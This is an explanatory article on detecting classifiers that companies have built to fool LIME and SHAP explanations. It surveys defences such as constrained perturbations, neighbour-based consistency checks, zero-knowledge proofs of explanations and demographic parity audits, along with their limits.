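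Another approach is to specify which combinations of feature values are possible. *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black-Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) presents CLIME, a version of LIME that lets the user state logical constraints, such as "nobody under 20 has more than five years of employment", and generates only perturbations that obey them. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, note that CLIME can counter scaffolded classifiers but needs discrete data and an expert to write the constraints. If the expert forgot a constraint, the company would still have a way to recognise the queries.

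SHLIME, by Chauhan and colleagues, multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value to combine LIME's resistance to weak detectors with SHAP's more gradual failure. On COMPAS, the combination kept identifying race until the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, reached about 0.75. It then got worse gradually.

This is weak protection, since a company that can recognise LIME's perturbations almost perfectly is well past that point. Chauhan and colleagues also didn't build a classifier designed to fool the combination, a limitation they acknowledge. The multiplication also causes problems. They justify it by saying that SHAP values lie between 0 and 1, but SHAP values can be negative, and the product of two negative values is positive. A feature that made refusal less likely according to both methods would then seem to make it more likely. And if the disguise reduces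 race's LIME value to zero, the product is zero whatever its SHAP value.

### Checking whether the answers fit

Carmichael and Scheirer keep the perturbations unchanged and check the model's outputs for signs of disguised behavior. Their method needs only the final classification, such as "high risk" or "low risk".

1. The auditor collects real records, preferably ones the company didn't train on, has the model classify them all, and sets a tenth aside.
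2. The auditor runs LIME or SHAP on the records in that tenth and keeps every perturbation with the model's answer.
3. For each perturbation, the auditor finds the 15 nearest real records among the other nine tenths and scores how well the answer fits theirs.
4. The auditor scores the real records in the tenth in the same way.
5. If the perturbations fit much worse than the real records, the auditor concludes that the model treats them differently.

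The score is

$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ is the distance to the farthest of the 15 neighbours with the same answer, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to the farthest with a different answer. If those distances are 2 and 3, the score is 0.6. It is 1 if all the neighbours have the same answer and 0 if none do.

In the COMPAS experiment, the biased rule labels an African-American defendant high-risk, along with most of the similar people in the data, who tend to be of the same race. The innocent rule is applied to the perturbations and labels about half of them low-risk. Those low-risk labels conflict with the neighbours' labels and get scores close to zero.

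Carmichael and Scheirer compare the two sets of scores by the areas under their cumulative distribution curves. This is roughly the same as subtracting the perturbations' average score from the real records' average. The table gives the result for models with and without the disguise, and gives both results where two disguised versions scored differently.

| Dataset | LIME, no disguise | LIME, disguise | SHAP, no disguise | SHAP, disguise |
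| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12, 0.13 |

A single threshold for each explainer flagged all the disguised models and no honest ones. For SHAP, any threshold from about 0 to 0.12 worked. For LIME, only thresholds from 0.11 to 0.12 worked, because the honest COMPAS model scored almost as high as the disguised models for Communities and Crime. That range is no wider than the standard deviation of the scores between runs, which was 0.01 to 0.02. Based on these rounded figures, the honest model would outscore one of those disguised models in roughly a quarter of runs.

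LIME does worse because its perturbations are less realistic, so even an undisguised model's outputs on them often differ from its outputs on the nearest real records. An auditor could do better by setting a separate threshold for each dataset, perhaps by training an undisguised model on the same records and measuring its score. The tests included only three undisguised models for each explainer, and all the models followed very simple rules. A complicated undisguised model whose output changes abruptly might cause more false alarms.

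The check doesn't require many queries. Carmichael and Scheirer found that the scoring hardly got worse when they used only a tenth of the COMPAS data, and that the result became fairly steady after about 1,000 perturbations in total. Most of the effort goes into collecting realistic records.

An auditor can use the same scores to repair explanations by discarding perturbations whose answers fit badly, drawing new ones until there are enough, and then running LIME or SHAP as usual. On COMPAS, this returned race to the top of the explanations. The repair failed for LIME on Communities and Crime with one innocent feature, where the sensitive feature appeared more often in second place but not in first. The detection test still flagged that model.

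### Companies that adapt

In these experiments, the company didn't know about the check. A company that knew could watch for a run of queries about nearly identical people and switch to the innocent rule for all of them. Carmichael and Scheirer suggest shuffling the queries so that consecutive ones concern different people. They also suggest sending the queries slowly, because thousands in an hour would look suspicious.

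The company could instead make its innocent rule give the same decisions that the nearest real records receive. This would evade the check, but it would also remove most of the disguise, because the rule would then reproduce the biased decisions and LIME would have a good chance of detecting that they depend on race.

A company with a good stand-in for race can avoid this trade-off. In the earlier example, models A and B agreed on every real record because A used race and B used a postcode that always matched it. Swapping the two features turns one model into the other but leaves the real records and all the distances unchanged, so both models get the same score on any check based on nearest neighbours.

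Carmichael and Scheirer didn't consider a company that uses the disguise only some of the time, though they cite work by Schneider and colleagues showing that occasional manipulation of explanations can be hard to detect.

### Proving that the calculation is correct

So far the auditor has run the explainer, but an applicant usually gets an explanation produced by the lender. The lender could run LIME on a different model from the one that made the decision, or try many random seeds and send the most flattering result. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prevent both while keeping the model secret.

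The lender first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the lender can't later find different weights that match it. The lender also fixes LIME's settings in advance so that it can't choose new ones for each applicant, although it can still test many settings on its own data before it commits.

The lender and the applicant must fix the randomness together. The lender commits to a random number in advance, and the applicant sends another with the application. A public formula generates the perturbations from the sum of the two numbers, so neither side can choose them.

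With each decision, the lender sends a zero-knowledge proof that the prediction and the LIME explanation both came from the committed model and settings. Such a proof lets the applicant verify a claim without seeing the secret information behind it. To save time, the proof compares the surrogate's error plus penalty with a known lower bound for any surrogate, rather than repeating the whole fit. If the lender's surrogate has a total of 4.02 and the bound is 4.00, no other surrogate could improve on it by more than 0.02.

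For small neural networks, making a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes, checking it took at most about 0.12 seconds, and the proof was no larger than 13 kilobytes. A variant called BorderLIME first looks for the closest input that gets a different decision and explains the model there, which avoids a neighbourhood where every input gets the same decision. Its proofs took nearly five minutes to make and 0.3 seconds to check.

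These models were tiny. The networks had two layers of 16 units, the random forests had five or six trees, and LIME used 300 perturbations instead of its default 5,000. Proofs for a full-sized credit model would probably take much longer, although the lender would do most of that work.

A correct proof can still come with a misleading explanation. Suppose the lender commits to a scaffolded classifier. The detector and both rules are parts of one model, so the lender does use the same model for the decision and the explanation. The proof then shows only that the lender calculated the innocent-looking explanation correctly.

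Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof can't prevent manipulation when the model is corrupt, for instance because the company trained it to make biased predictions whose explanations look unbiased. They suggest adding a proof of training, which would show that the model came from a stated procedure. Someone would still have to check that the procedure doesn't train the model to hide bias. Yadav and colleagues describe ExpProof as a complement to faithful and robust explanations.

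### Comparing real decisions

An auditor who suspects discrimination can skip the explanation and compare how often each group gets a favourable decision. Dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives the demographic parity ratio, which is 1 if the rates are equal and 0 if one group never gets a favourable decision.

This would have exposed the 2020 classifiers. On COMPAS, the version built to fool LIME labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and nobody else, so the ratio was 0. The versions built to fool SHAP followed the biased rule less often. If the decisions that departed from the rule were spread evenly across the groups, their ratios would be about 0.10 on COMPAS, 0.25 on German Credit and 0.33 on Communities and Crime.

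The disguise doesn't help the company here, because the check uses real records. The auditor should use decisions the company has already made, since the company might recognise a test from the account or the timing. The records also have to be complete or randomly chosen, because a company that picks them could leave out the worst cases. Small samples can mislead too, since with 100 people in each group and approval rates near 50%, a gap of up to 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

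A gap in approval rates doesn't show what caused it. Suppose 80% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants earn more than a certain amount. One lender approves exactly those applicants. Another ignores income and approves a random 80% of men and 40% of women. Both approve women at half the rate of men, a ratio of 0.5, but only the second lender's model uses gender.

An auditor could tell these two lenders apart by comparing men and women with similar incomes. Among applicants above the income limit, the first lender approves everyone, while the second still approves 80% of the men and 40% of the women. But if every man earned more than the limit and every woman earned less, the auditor would have no men and women on the same side of the limit to compare. The auditor could instead change only the gender in a record and query the model again. This works if the altered record still looks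 real, but if other columns reveal the person's gender, the company could recognise the query as a test.

Equal approval rates for women and men don't rule out discrimination either. A model could refuse women with high incomes and approve an equal number with low incomes, and the overall rates would still match.

### The limits of query-only audits

A fixed model gives the same answer to the same input whoever sends it. So if the auditor's queries differ from real records by $\delta$, as defined above, any rate measured on the queries is within $\delta$ of the rate on real records. With a $\delta$ of 0.05 for female applicants, a refusal rate of 30% in the audit means a real rate between 25% and 35%, apart from sampling error. The guarantee fails if the company can recognise the auditor in some other way. The auditor also can't easily be sure that $\delta$ is small, since a detector that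 finds no difference may be a poor one.

Rare misconduct takes many queries to find. If a model treats a share $p$ of applicants unlawfully, and the auditor would recognise such a case on seeing it, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ random cases is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For a share of 1%, it takes 299 cases to reach 95%. For a share of 0.1%, it takes about 3,000.

Applicants could also pool their decisions and explanations and check them for contradictions. Yadav and colleagues consider this impractical for individuals, and cite a 2024 result by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg that auditing local explanations in this way is hard. It is hard because two explanations can contradict each other only if they both apply to some of the same cases. If each explanation applied only to people on the same side of the median as the applicant for all 17 features, and the features were independent, two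 random applicants would match about once in 131,000 pairs.

An auditor needs unrealistic queries or access to the model to find out whether a lender uses race or a perfect stand-in. With the weights and code, the auditor can run the model where the company can't see the queries and check whether the program reads the race column. With the training data, the auditor could build a generator of realistic inputs and look for bias in the past decisions that the model learned from.

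Some manipulation can be hard to find even with access to the model. A neural network could learn to behave like a scaffolded classifier without having a separate part that an auditor could identify. The auditor also has to know that the weights belong to the model that decides real cases. A commitment like ExpProof's could help with that if the lender had to prove that each decision came from the committed model.
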